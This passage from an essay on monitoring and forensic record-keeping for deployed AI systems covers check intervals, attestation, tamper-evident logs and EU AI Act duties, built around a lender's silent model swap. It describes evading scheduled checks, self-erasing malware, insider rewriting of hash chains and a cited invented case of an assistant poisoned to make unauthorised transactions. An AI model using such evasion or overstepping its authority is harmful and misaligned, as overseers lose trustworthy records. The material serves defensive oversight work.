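The formula includes the harm done before detection but not the cost of reviewing unaffected applications afterwards because the fault's exact timing is uncertain. The period to review is longer than the fault by T on average, and the batch scores 1,800 applications an hour, so each fault leads to about 1,800T needless reviews. If a review costs $1, the expected cost per hour becomes c/T + λT(h/2 + 1,800), and the best interval falls to about five minutes. An operator that expects to answer to applicants or a regulator therefore has reason to check more often than it would just to limit the damage.

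The idea comes from research on inspecting machinery. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published "Optimum Checking Procedures" in 1963, and a later paper, *An Inspection Policy Model for Production Facilities*, treats Barlow's work as the classical model. These models cover systems whose failures are found only through inspection, much like a silently swapped model file. The later model counts revenue only for time when the facility is known to be working. This fits the lender's position after an incident, because a score it can't vouch for is almost as much trouble as a wrong one.

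Exact schedules are hard to compute. According to *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, the standard procedure involves guessing the time of the first check and repeating the whole calculation until the result is precise enough. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* avoids this by assuming checks are frequent enough to be described by a continuous rate, and gives an explicit solution when loss is proportional to the time a failure goes undetected.

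The square-root formula makes the same assumption about loss, along with several others:

- **Faults come at a constant rate.** In practice they cluster around deployments. The best number of checks per hour grows with the square root of the fault rate, so if faults are 100 times as likely in the hour after a deployment, the lender should check ten times as often in that hour.
- **Readings are perfect.** If each reading independently misses half the time, the mean delay is 1.5T, and the best interval for the lender drops from 14 minutes to about 8. Parmigiani (1996) solved the general problem for tests that make mistakes and take time.
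- **Readings are instant.** The digest of a very large model file can take more than a minute to compute, so a monitor can't always take one every minute.
- **Faults last until a reading finds them.** The lender's fault ended after 40 minutes without any help from the hourly monitor.
- **Harm grows steadily with time.** An agent that sends one large payment to the wrong account does most of its harm in the first second.

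The last of these worries matters most for systems that can act irreversibly. Periodic readings at any practical interval are a poor defence against a single disastrous action. The formula is more useful for faults like the lender's, in which each extra minute adds roughly the same number of wrong results. For an operator that can't estimate the probability of failure, the paper on optimum checking schedules also derives a minimax schedule, which keeps the worst-case cost as low as possible.

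### What a good reading proves

A good reading doesn't prove anything about the minutes before or after it. The lender's hourly records establish that the right file was in use at 02:00 and at 03:00, but they give only a reason to think it was in use between those times.

The strength of that reason depends on how often the state changes and changes back. If the lender has one 40-minute fault per 720 hours, only about one in 2,160 of the hours between two good readings contains a fault, so an investigator can be fairly confident that nothing went wrong in any particular one. But over the 8,760 hours in a year, hourly readings will miss about four of the lender's twelve faults, so a clean record is poor evidence that nothing went wrong all year.

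*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, a November 2026 paper on checking proofs while a system runs, applies a stricter standard. Its monitor classifies each condition as established, violated or unknown, and treats missing or stale evidence as unknown. The paper also argues that periodic monitoring can't protect an assumption that may fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action. A preventive guarantee needs either an argument that covers the whole interval, such as a limit on how much the state can change between observations, or an atomic check, which joins the check and the action so that nothing can change between them.

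This objection is correct, but it applies more to prevention than to investigation. An investigator who knows when a gap between checks began and ended can usually work with a reasonable assumption about what happened in it, unless somebody was trying to hide what happened.

Research on remote attestation, in which a machine sends signed evidence of its software, calls the problem of changes that go unseen between checks "time-of-check to time-of-use" (TOCTOU). The classic example in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) is malware that infects a device, does its work and erases itself before the next attestation. An attacker who knows the schedule can start just after a check, so the chance of catching an attack shorter than the interval is zero, rather than the d/T that applies when an attack of length d starts at a random time in an interval of length T.

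*TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) describes a second window, which opens when a monitor reads several machines at different times. Suppose the lender runs its model on ten servers and the monitor takes five minutes to read them all. The first server could load the outdated file after the monitor has read it but before the monitor reads the tenth. Ten good readings would not show that all ten servers had the right file at any one moment.

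### Recording changes as they happen

The most direct remedy is to record every change when it happens, instead of waiting for the next reading. The 2020 TOCTOU paper proposes a design called RATA that does this for small embedded devices. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) explains that a small hardware component monitors the memory holding the device's program and stores the current time in a protected area whenever anything modifies that memory. At the next attestation, the verifier compares this time with that of the last authorised update. Malware can restore the original program, but that is also a modification, so the component records a later time. A second version, for devices without a clock, uses the times of the verifier's challenges.

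This design would not have helped the lender much if copied directly. RATA stores only the latest modification time, so the repair at 02:52 would have replaced the entry from 02:12. If the repair was an authorised update, the 03:00 comparison would have passed. The design works against malware because any change malware makes to erase its traces is also unauthorised. The lender needs a log that adds an entry for every change. Entries at 02:12 and 02:52 would have identified exactly the 1,200 affected applications.

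Change-triggered records give exact times and use almost no resources while nothing is happening, but they cover only changes that reach the trigger. A company that hosts a model for others may replace it without notifying anyone, and a safeguard that crashes may produce no event. An empty record can mean that nothing changed or that the trigger is broken. Polling (taking readings on a schedule) gives rougher times but can find a bad state however it came about, including one that existed before the monitor started.

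Most operators should use both change records, which show when changes happened, and scheduled readings, which catch changes the trigger missed. Some reporting tools already allow this. Spina and colleagues list several ways for a machine to publish its attestation results, and one of them, the network-management protocol YANG Push, supports both periodic and on-change reports.

### Random timing and self-measurement

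An operator worried about attackers can also make the schedule unpredictable. Suppose an attacker needs the outdated file in place for 40 minutes. If the lender takes its hourly reading on the hour, it has no chance of catching an attack that starts at five past. If it takes the reading at a random moment within each hour, it has a 2/3 chance of catching an attack that fits within one clock hour. The attacker's best plan is to start 20 minutes before the hour, so that the attack is split evenly between two hours, but the chance of catching it is still 5/9, or about 56%.

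Random timing slightly delays the detection of ordinary faults. The mean delay for a lasting fault rises from 30 to 35 minutes, and two successive readings can now be almost two hours apart. The method also fails if the attacker can tell that a reading is about to happen, for example because the monitor logs in a minute beforehand.

Another approach separates how often a machine takes readings from how often anyone collects them. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) describes a design for low-cost devices that run unattended. The device measures its own software on a schedule and stores each result with the time and a code that only a holder of a secret key can compute. A verifier collects the results later. Malware on the device can delete or alter stored results, but it can't forge replacements, so the verifier will detect the tampering at the next collection.

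The measuring interval determines how long a fault can last without being recorded, while the collection interval determines how long the operator waits to learn of it. If the lender's server measured itself every five minutes and the monitor collected the results hourly, the 03:00 collection would include all eight bad readings. The lender would learn of the fault eight minutes after it ended, too late to stop it, but could reconstruct it as precisely as with five-minute polling.

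ERASMUS keeps the results in a fixed-size rolling buffer, where new entries replace the oldest, so the verifier has to collect results before they are overwritten. At these intervals, the buffer needs room for 12 readings. If it had room for only ten, the server would overwrite the good readings from 02:05 and 02:10 before the 03:00 collection. The last good reading before the fault would then be from 02:00, and the number of applications to review would grow from 1,350 to 1,650.

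The design also needs a clock that malware can't change. Otherwise, malware could discard a bad measurement, set the clock back and leave, so that the device takes a clean measurement for the same time slot. Carpent and colleagues recommend keeping on-demand attestation, especially for just before or after a software update, when the operator wants a fresh measurement. An on-demand measurement after the 02:12 deployment would have been the simplest way to detect the lender's fault.

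### Saving a buffer when something goes wrong

A rolling buffer can also hold detailed readings that are too large to store all the time, and save them permanently only when something goes wrong. Event data recorders in cars, for example, hold recent measurements such as speed, braking and throttle position in temporary memory, and save them when a crash passes a set threshold or triggers an airbag.

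US rules from 2006 required cars with an event data recorder to capture the 5 seconds before a crash, at two readings a second. Later research found that 5 seconds was often too short to show the critical manoeuvres in crashes at intersections or where a car leaves the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road safety agency, therefore raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, which increases the readings of each quantity from about 10 to about 200.

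The original deadline was September 2027, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced it with a phased one. The longer recording becomes mandatory for 25% of a manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles from September 1, 2028, and for all of them from September 1, 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers and some specially built vehicles. Until September 1, 2028, a 5-second recording still satisfies the rule.

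Manufacturers had argued that they needed time to fit more permanent memory and more backup power. A crash can cut the car's electricity, and the recorder must then finish copying the buffer on its remaining charge. An AI operator faces a similar problem if the buffer is in the memory of a server that fails, or that somebody restarts, before the buffer has been copied.

Suppose the lender's monitor records the model version every ten seconds, keeps the last 30 minutes of records, and saves them whenever a five-minute reading fails. The failed reading at 02:15 would save the records since 01:45, and investigators could place the swap within a ten-second window, in which the batch scored about five applications. The version takes up so little space that the lender could keep every record permanently. A buffer makes more sense for bulky evidence, such as the full text in an agent's context.

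This arrangement, like the recorder in a car, depends on the trigger and the length of the buffer. A car crash is easy to detect because it jolts the car, but a wrong model file gives no such signal. If the hourly reading were the only trigger, both readings would pass and the monitor would save nothing. If a reading first failed at 02:45, a 30-minute buffer would go back only to 02:15 and miss the swap. The buffer has to be longer than the longest detection delay the operator expects. The failures in Wu's study of one OpenClaw assistant went undetected for at least 13 hours, so a 30-minute buffer would have lost the beginning of each one.

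### Published guidance on how often to check

Published guidance seldom specifies an interval. Rao and colleagues' NIST report leaves open how often monitoring should happen and whether time or events should determine it. It also repeats questions from the literature, such as what should trigger a new evaluation and when an operator should stop re-evaluating a model. The formulas above give part of the answer. The interval should depend on how often faults occur, how long they last, how quickly they do harm, how reliable the readings are, and how much uncertainty the operator can accept after an incident.

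The MITRE framework from Spina and colleagues has the most detailed policy on intervals. Its runtime checks run every 60 seconds by default, but operators must be able to change the interval and must publish the current value with the results, so that recipients can judge how old the evidence might be. A statement that a machine complies with a requirement should expire on a schedule that matches the interval, and any failed check cancels it immediately.

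Publishing the interval is a particularly good idea because readers can't interpret a clean record without it. "No faults found" is stronger evidence with a reading every minute than with a reading every day. The expiry rule is useful too, but it only limits how long a false statement can remain in force. If the lender's monitor had issued a one-hour certificate at 02:00, the certificate would have been wrong for 40 of its 60 minutes, and no failed check would have cancelled it.

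For industrial control systems, Spina and colleagues add that checking more than once per control cycle adds no security. The lender's monitoring interval has a similar lower limit. Its batch scores one application every two seconds, so taking readings more often than that would not reduce the number of applications to review.

HITRUST, which certifies companies' security practices, currently requires organisations to monitor an AI model's inputs and outputs "on at least a monthly basis" for signs of attack, and to confirm that filters and other guardrails are working. A single monthly snapshot would have only about one chance in 1,080 of falling within a 40-minute fault. A monthly review of stored inputs and outputs is better because it can cover every application since the last review, but a fault that began just after one review could still run for a month before anyone looked. The requirement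 makes sense as a minimum that an assessor can verify, but a lender whose model runs every night should monitor it more often.

The guidelines in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommend more frequent and more detailed monitoring for systems with a higher risk rating. Operators should revisit the arrangement after a model update or a change in how people use the system. They should also set a target for mean time to detection and decide in advance what to do if they exceed it, such as calling in an outside auditor. The guidelines give no figures, but operators can calculate a monitoring interval from their target. If readings are reliable, a mean delay of five minutes requires a reading every ten minutes. If each reading independently has a 50% chance of missing the problem, the same delay requires a reading about every three minutes and 20 seconds.

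A target for the mean delay has a serious flaw because it counts only the faults that somebody detects. Suppose all the lender's faults last 40 minutes and the monitor takes hourly readings. It will miss a third of the faults and detect the rest after an average of 20 minutes. If the faults instead lasted until somebody repaired them, the same monitor would miss none, but the average delay would be 30 minutes, which looks worse. An operator should therefore also specify the shortest fault that the monitor must never miss. The monitoring interval can be no longer than that fault.

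## What a monitoring record should contain and how long it should be kept

A monitoring record is the stored result of one reading. If it contains only the word "fail", it is of little use a month later, even if the reading was well timed. Its fields should help an investigator find out when the problem started and ended, what was running, which decisions the problem affected, who knew about it, and what they did.

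Kostakis Bouzoukas's essay *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review, describes a hypothetical case in which a regulator asks why a firm's AI tool gave one customer complaint a low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no record linking the complaint to the tool's output and any human review. Bouzoukas wants each case file to include a "system in force" record, with the model or build identifier, the instructions and key settings, and the approval of any material change. If a system scores a loan at 02:31 with nobody present, this information has to come from what the system stored at the time.

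### From questions to fields

The record needs the time of each reading and the source of that time so that investigators can date the start and end of a fault. Suppose the monitor reads the lender's model version every five minutes, but its clock runs two minutes behind the batch log's. It takes its last good reading before a fault at 02:10 and its first good reading afterward at 02:55, but records them as 02:08 and 02:53. The lender then unnecessarily reviews 60 applications scored between 02:08 and 02:10, and skips 60 scored between 02:53 and 02:55 that the fault may have affected. A sequence number that rises by one with each record preserves the order of the readings even if somebody resets the clock.

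The record should state exactly what was checked, such as the model file in memory on a particular server, and include the expected and observed values, so that investigators can establish what was running. For a model file, these values are digests. An investigator can use the observed digest to identify a wrong file, perhaps as last quarter's model, and the expected digest to check whether the approved list was wrong. The record of a statistical check should also include the threshold, because it may change, and an approval rate of 52% that passes tonight could fail next month.

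The record should list the versions of the model, the system prompt and the policy (here, the lender's rules for turning scores into decisions), even if the monitor checked only one of them, because a new prompt may work well with one model and badly with another. If the system uses a retrieval store, the record should identify a saved snapshot of it, because investigators can't recover the documents it held from a refresh date alone.

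The affected decisions are easier to find if each record includes the number of the last application scored. To answer the questions about people, the record must also identify the monitor and include any alert, its recipient and any response. The response usually comes later, so the monitor should add it as a new record that cites the original's number, and leave the original unchanged.

### The record from 02:15

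Suppose the batch starts at midnight. The lender's record from 02:15 might then look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | 48,211 |
| Time of reading | 02:15:00 |
| Clock source | Company time server, last synchronised at 02:00 |
| Monitor | Model checker 2, software version 3.1 |
| Subject | Model file in memory, scoring server |
| Expected value | Digest starting 7c1e (model 2.4) |
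| Observed value | Digest starting 3f9a (model 2.3) |
| Threshold | Exact match |
| Result | Fail |
| Lending policy | Version 31 |
| System prompt | Not used in this service |
| Retrieval store | Not used in this service |
| Last application scored | 4,050 |
| Alert | Sent to on-call engineer at 02:15:02 |
| Response | None yet |

The record includes entries for the prompt and the retrieval store because a blank could mean either that the service has none or that the monitor failed to read them.

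Record 48,210, from 02:10, contains the expected digest and application number 3,900. Record 48,219, from 02:55, contains the expected digest again and application number 5,250. Subtracting the first application number from the second gives 1,350 applications to review, so nobody has to match two clocks.

An investigator needs the deployment log to find out who loaded the outdated file and why, because the monitoring record does not contain this information. If the monitor can read an identifier for the latest deployment, it would be a useful field to add to the record.

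### Why the monitor must store good readings too

The record should include checks that passed, although many monitoring tools report only problems. Suppose the lender stored only failed readings and the batch ran until 06:00. It would have eight readings, from 02:15 to 02:50, but no evidence that the right model was in use at 02:10 or 02:55. A missing reading could mean either that the check passed or that the monitor wasn't running. The lender would have to treat all 10,800 applications in that night's batch as doubtful, instead of 1,350, and it would have little evidence about the night before.

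Records of passed checks should also include the observed value. Suppose the lender discovers in March that its approved list had included the outdated file since January. If each record contains the digest the monitor saw, a program can compare them all with the corrected list in seconds. With only the word "pass" in each record, the lender could not tell which of the past two months' checks should have failed.

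Storage is no obstacle for a check like this one. Five-minute readings produce 105,120 records a year, which take up about 105 megabytes at one kilobyte each.

### How access limits an investigation

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, an August position paper, organise the investigation of AI systems around what the investigator can reach. Their process model has four phases and three levels of access:

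| Phase | White-box (model and training data) | Grey-box (logs and deployment) | Black-box (inputs and outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, training data and all logs | Logs, prompts, retrieval store, agent's tool use | Inputs, outputs and timing |
| Preservation | Hash and sign the files, record their origin | Freeze copies of logs, store and settings | Keep transcripts, times and reported version |
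| Analysis | Compare weights, trace behaviour to training data | Match up logs, replay what is available | Probe the system or build an imitation |
| Reporting | Detailed account of causes | Partial reconstruction | Low-confidence findings about behaviour |

They illustrate it with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's supplier has white-box access and traces the steering with high confidence to poisoned fine-tuning data. The financial firm has grey-box access and finds with medium confidence that the suspicious entry in its retrieval store doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own. The regulator starts with only the reported outputs and can show that the behaviour was systematic, but not where it came from. It later learns that the supplier has already updated the model.

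The paper also ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the chips' memory go first, followed by the context window (the full text the model had in front of it), network traffic, the server's memory, logs, the retrieval store, the agent's saved memory and traces, the model weights, and finally the training data. Investigators should collect the fastest-disappearing evidence they can reach. But they can usually get the first few items only if the operator was already recording them, and the supplier usually holds the most durable evidence.

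The paper distinguishes forensics from continuous monitoring because forensics begins after an incident. In practice the two are hard to separate, since someone investigating an overnight fault depends on what the monitor stored. A lender has white-box access to its own model, but a rejected applicant may have only the decision letter. Monitoring records that the lender can share without exposing the model would give the applicant's expert evidence to examine.

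Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their workflow on a collection of real investigations. Their confidence levels are also a little too simple, because investigators who have the model's weights may still not reach a high-confidence answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves caution that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard to reproduce in large models.

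### Why replay may fail

One way to investigate a wrong output is to run the same input again. This would work well for the lender if its models always give the same score to the same application and it kept both model files. It could rescore the 1,350 doubtful applications with each file and compare the results with the original scores. Wherever the two models give different scores, the lender can tell which one produced the original. If the scores differ often enough, it could work out which model scored most of the 300 applications on either side of the failed readings and date the swap to within seconds. The lender should therefore keep the outdated file, which an engineer cleaning up after the incident might well delete.

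Replay is much less reliable for language models and agents. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the result may depend on the model version, input preparation, sampling settings, random seed, retrieval store, tool state and request routing. A hosted model may have changed or no longer be available. Even if everything is preserved, an agent that takes a harmful action in 1% of runs will look harmless in all of 100 independent replays about 37% of the time. A replay that does produce the action shows a possible cause, but the original action may have had a different one. The original output and context are therefore better evidence than replays.

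The paper therefore calls for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context that produced it. Ordinary remote attestation doesn't connect the software on a machine to a particular answer. The lender's 02:15 record doesn't either. Application 4,030, for example, went through 40 seconds before the reading.

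The scoring service could narrow this gap by attaching the digest of the loaded model to every score. That would identify the 1,200 wrong scores directly, but only if the service computes the digest from the model in memory. If it copies a version label from a settings file, every score that night could be labelled with the expected version even though a different model produced it. The monitor's separate readings would reveal the mismatch. For a hosted model, the provider would have to link each output to the model that produced it. The paper notes this need but doesn't offer a design.

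### The evidence record in the five-plane architecture

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a different kind of record, built around authority. In this June 2026 design, one "reasoning plane" decides whether an agent may take an action, and four others (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out the decision. Each decision produces one evidence record with six parts:

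- the full chain of people and agents who delegated the authority
- the decision, which may be to narrow or modify the action as well as to allow or refuse it
- the policy clauses behind it
- a report from each of the four planes on whether it did its part
- identifiers linking the record to related ones
- a cryptographic seal

In one worked example, an agent retrieves a quarterly report for a user. The system lets the agent proceed but removes its permission to write to outside folders and replaces personal details in the report with tokens. The evidence record includes both interventions and the clauses that required them, whereas an ordinary access log might show only a successful read.

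The six parts do not include the model version, the system prompt or the state of the retrieval store. If the lender's batch ran under this architecture, it could produce 1,200 valid evidence records for the 1,200 wrong scores, each showing that the job had permission to score that application. The design is also meant to reproduce the same decision from the same inputs, but this applies to the policy engine and not to the agent's reasoning. The architecture would be more useful for the deployment at 02:12. If an agent had loaded the file, the evidence record would show on whose authority it acted, which the 02:15 monitoring record can't, so an operator of agents needs both kinds of record.

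Tallam rightly insists that investigators must be able to tell a missing record from a period in which nothing happened. The design also aims to let an auditor with only some of the records set an outer limit on what the agent did. In a test on a thousand synthetic workflows, this limit always included every real action. The definition also requires the limit to tighten as more records become available, but the paper reports that in the test it "never shrinks" as records are added, which seems to be the opposite.

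### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed public rules on these records. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including scoring the creditworthiness of individuals, so the lender's service would be on the list if it operated in the EU. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, the five most relevant articles stand as follows:

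| Article | Main duty | Start date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Systems must be able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Providers keep the logs they control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployers monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 72 | Providers collect and analyse performance data under a monitoring plan | 2 August 2026 |
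| 73 | Providers report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |

Under the Act, a provider develops a system or has one developed under its own name, and a deployer uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own model is both. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the first three articles start to apply on 2 August 2028.

Articles 72 and 73 have therefore formally started to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. But both articles bind providers of "high-risk" systems, and that term is defined in Chapter III, so they probably bind no one before December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will also be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

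None of the five articles sets a monitoring interval or requires signatures. It is less clear whether they require records between uses. *Article 12*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, calls for automatic event logs "over the lifetime of the system", which could include idle periods. The logged events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, meaning unplanned changes that affect compliance or the system's purpose. An overnight swap of the model file could well qualify, so a log of scores alone may be inadequate. But a good reading at 02:10 hardly counts as an event, so a lender could probably comply by recording changes without taking scheduled readings.

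Article 12 sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. The list includes the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. All of these fields describe use, so a log containing only them would have no record of the periods between uses.

Article 72 leaves the details to the provider's monitoring plan. The 2026 amendments dropped a planned binding template. Under the replacement text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

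A record should include who learned of an incident and when, because the reporting deadlines in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* depend on when the provider learned of it. A provider must report a serious incident once it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of a link, between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

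The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A wrong loan score does not automatically qualify, but the lender's 1,200 scores might if the outdated model discriminated unlawfully. The Commission issued draft guidance on such cases in September 2025 but had not published a final version by last summer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

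Article 73 also forbids a provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later study of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. An urgent repair is arguably not an investigation, and the lender should not keep issuing wrong scores. The sensible course is to copy the outdated file, the settings and the logs before restoring the right model.

### How long to keep the records

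The six-month minimum is too short for many investigations. Wu's longest silent failure went unnoticed for 60 days. Under that minimum, the earliest logs of such a failure could be deleted about four months after its discovery, and somebody would have to complain, find a lawyer and request the logs before then. By contrast, the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years.

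The 2026 amendments set a five-year limit on the EU AI Office's power to impose fines relating to the AI systems it supervises, such as an assistant built by the company that developed its model. A company that deletes logs after six months could face a case four years later with no logs from the period in question. The amendments also let the AI Office order these companies to retain data, but an order can't recover deleted data. An operator therefore needs a way to suspend routine deletion as soon as it learns of an incident.

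However, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, and the AI Act leaves that law in force. Changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when White & Case published its summary in July.

The operator can avoid much of the conflict by storing different kinds of data separately. The lender's 02:15 record contains nothing about an applicant except the application number, so the lender can reasonably keep such records for years. The applications themselves, which include names and incomes, need a shorter retention period and stricter access controls. But if the lender deletes everything about the applicants, it will know that the wrong model ran for 40 minutes and have no way to contact the people affected. It should keep at least the application number, the score, the decision and the applicant's contact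 details for as long as the applicant can challenge the result.

The most useful evidence about an agent is often the most private. An email assistant's context window, for example, may include a week of somebody's correspondence. The operator could encrypt the full text, delete it after a few months, and keep only a cryptographic digest for longer. The digest can confirm that another copy matches the original but can't reveal the text. The remaining records must still be verifiable after the deletion, and Tallam notes that an operator must either keep the proofs needed for this or accept a cutoff date before which it can no longer check the set of records.

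An operator that rents a model can't rely on the provider to keep a copy of its inputs and outputs. In 2025, OpenAI's default was to keep API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, with exceptions for legal requirements, and some customers could arrange for shorter retention or none. Providers revise these terms, so an operator should check the current ones. If a fault ran for 60 days before anyone noticed, a provider with a 30-day limit would already have deleted the first month of evidence. The six-month duty in Article 26 covers only logs under the deployer's control, so it would not preserve the provider's copy. The operator should store its own copy of each input and output, along with the model version the provider reported.

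The best way to find out whether these arrangements work is to try them. Bouzoukas proposes regular "proof drills", in which staff reconstruct one recent case from the records within a set time, perhaps 72 hours. The lender should also try an application near the end of its retention period, because the applicant's file may still exist when the model file used to score it does not.

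## Signing and linking records so that changes show

A complete record is of little use to an outsider if the lender could have edited it. Changing the result of the 02:15 reading from "fail" to "pass" takes one database command, and an ordinary log may look normal afterwards. Digests and signatures can reveal such an edit, though they don't prevent it.

### Digests and signatures

The digests in the lender's records so far identify model files, but a program can compute a record's digest the same way. A common method, SHA-256, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so anyone who has a reliable copy of a record's digest can tell whether the record has changed.

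Anyone can compute a digest, so the monitor needs a digital signature to show that a record came from it. The monitor has two keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to everyone. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the record, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record. Forging a signature without the private key should be infeasible.

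HMAC takes less computation than signatures and uses one secret key both to make a tag and to check it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses HMAC tags on users' messages in a gateway that decides which tools an AI agent may use. The gateway needs each user's key to check the tags, so it could also forge them. As Kodathala acknowledges, the tags therefore prove nothing to an outsider who distrusts the operator. The lender needs signatures if it wants a rejected applicant's expert to be able to check its records.

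Both methods work on exact bytes. "02:15" and "2:15" are the same time but have different digests, so the monitor must write every record in one fixed format, with the fields in a set order. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) treats this as a security matter, because two systems might otherwise compute different digests for what they treat as the same event.

### A chain of three records

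Signing each record separately protects it only from people who don't have the key. The lender does have the key, so it could replace the 02:15 record and sign the replacement. An outsider could detect this by keeping a copy of every record's digest, which is a lot to ask of an outsider. A hash chain reduces the job to keeping one digest, because each record's digest depends on all the records before it:

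h_n = H(h_{n−1}, n, content)

Here H is the digest function, n is the record's sequence number, and h_{n−1} is the digest of the previous record. With invented digests, shortened to four characters, three of the lender's records might look like this:

| Sequence number | Time | Result | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,210 | 02:10 | Pass | a41c | 5be2 |
| 48,211 | 02:15 | Fail | 5be2 | 90d7 |
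| 48,212 | 02:20 | Fail | 90d7 | c33f |

Suppose somebody changes the result in record 48,211 to "pass". A program that recomputes the record's digest now gets, say, 1e08, which doesn't match the stored 90d7. If the editor replaces the stored digest too, the mismatch moves to record 48,212, which still lists 90d7 as the previous digest.

Deleting record 48,211 leaves a gap in the sequence numbers, and record 48,212 then refers to a digest that no remaining record has. Renumbering record 48,212 to close the gap changes its digest. If somebody swaps the last two records, record 48,212 immediately follows a record with the digest 5be2 instead of the one with the digest 90d7.

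The log in aiAuthZ uses the same formula. Its checking program recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first break, identifying it as a missing number, a wrong previous digest or altered content. Investigators then know where to look, but they need another copy of the log to see what the original record contained.

### Full rewrites and external anchors

A chain does not protect against someone who can rewrite all of it. To hide the lender's fault, an insider could change the eight failed readings and recompute every digest from there to the newest record. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes a logging library that recorded about 44,600 chained events a second on one processor core. At that speed, an insider could rebuild a year of the lender's records, 105,120 in all, in under three seconds. If the monitor also signs its records, the insider needs the signing key, but at many companies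 the administrators who can alter the records also manage the key.

The remedy is an external anchor, a copy of the chain's latest digest kept where the log's operator can't change it. If the lender sends the digest c33f to another company at 02:20, any later change to record 48,212 or any earlier record will produce a digest that doesn't match that copy. The other company can hold the digest without seeing the records or learning what they contain.

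According to Brömme, an anchor shows that the digest existed no later than the time of anchoring, but not when the monitor made the record or whether the record is true. Someone could therefore falsify records between anchors. If the lender anchors hourly, an engineer who notices the outdated file at 02:52 has eight minutes to replace all eight failed readings, and the 03:00 anchor will then cover the false version. If the lender anchors after every reading, the other company already has digests covering all eight by 02:52.

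Anchors also help reveal when somebody has removed the newest records. A chain cut off after record 48,210 is still valid, because no later record refers to the missing ones, but an anchor from 02:20 can show that the chain once reached record 48,212. Records made since the last anchor can still be removed without detection by this method.

An operator could also keep two chains, one with the failed readings for its own engineers and one without them for the regulator. Both would pass every check. Exposing this requires an independent witness, such as the lender's auditor, to countersign each new digest. The witness has to refuse to sign a different digest for a sequence number it has already signed, and anyone who relies on the log has to reject any digest without the witness's signature.

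Most of these techniques are decades old. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces the linking of timestamps back to a 1991 paper by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta. Their company, Surety, later published a weekly cryptographic digest among the notices in The New York Times. A newspaper is a good anchor for such records because nobody can take back every printed copy.

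### Checking one record without the whole log

If an applicant's expert wants to check only the 02:15 record in a chain, they still need every record from 02:15 up to the next anchored digest. The lender may not want to hand those over, particularly if the log also contains other applicants' decisions.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, solves this by combining digests in pairs. Take the eight failed readings, from 02:15 to 02:50. The monitor computes a digest of each record, then a digest of each pair of digests, which leaves four. It pairs those to get two, and pairs the two to get one, called the root. The lender anchors the root. To check the 02:15 record, the expert follows the path from that record upwards:

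1. Compute the digest of the 02:15 record.
2. Combine it with the digest of the 02:20 record, which the lender supplies.
3. Combine the result with the digest covering 02:25 and 02:30.
4. Combine that result with the digest covering the four readings from 02:35 to 02:50, and compare it with the anchored root.

If the digests match, the record was in the log when the lender anchored it. The expert needs three digests from the lender and sees none of the other seven records. Each doubling of the log adds one digest. For a full year of the lender's readings, the expert needs 17 digests, or 544 bytes, instead of the full log of about 105 megabytes.

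Certificate Transparency, the largest use of this method, is a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Outsiders can check that a certificate is in a log and that entries have only been added to the log since they last looked. AI operators have no equivalent yet. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording the decisions that authorise an agent's actions, combines the two structures. It chains individual records, periodically computes a Merkle root over a batch of them, and has an outside service timestamp the root.

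A Merkle proof shows only that one record is in the log. The expert should also ask for the records on either side and check that the sequence numbers are consecutive, in case the log contains two accounts of the same reading.

### Tests and measured costs

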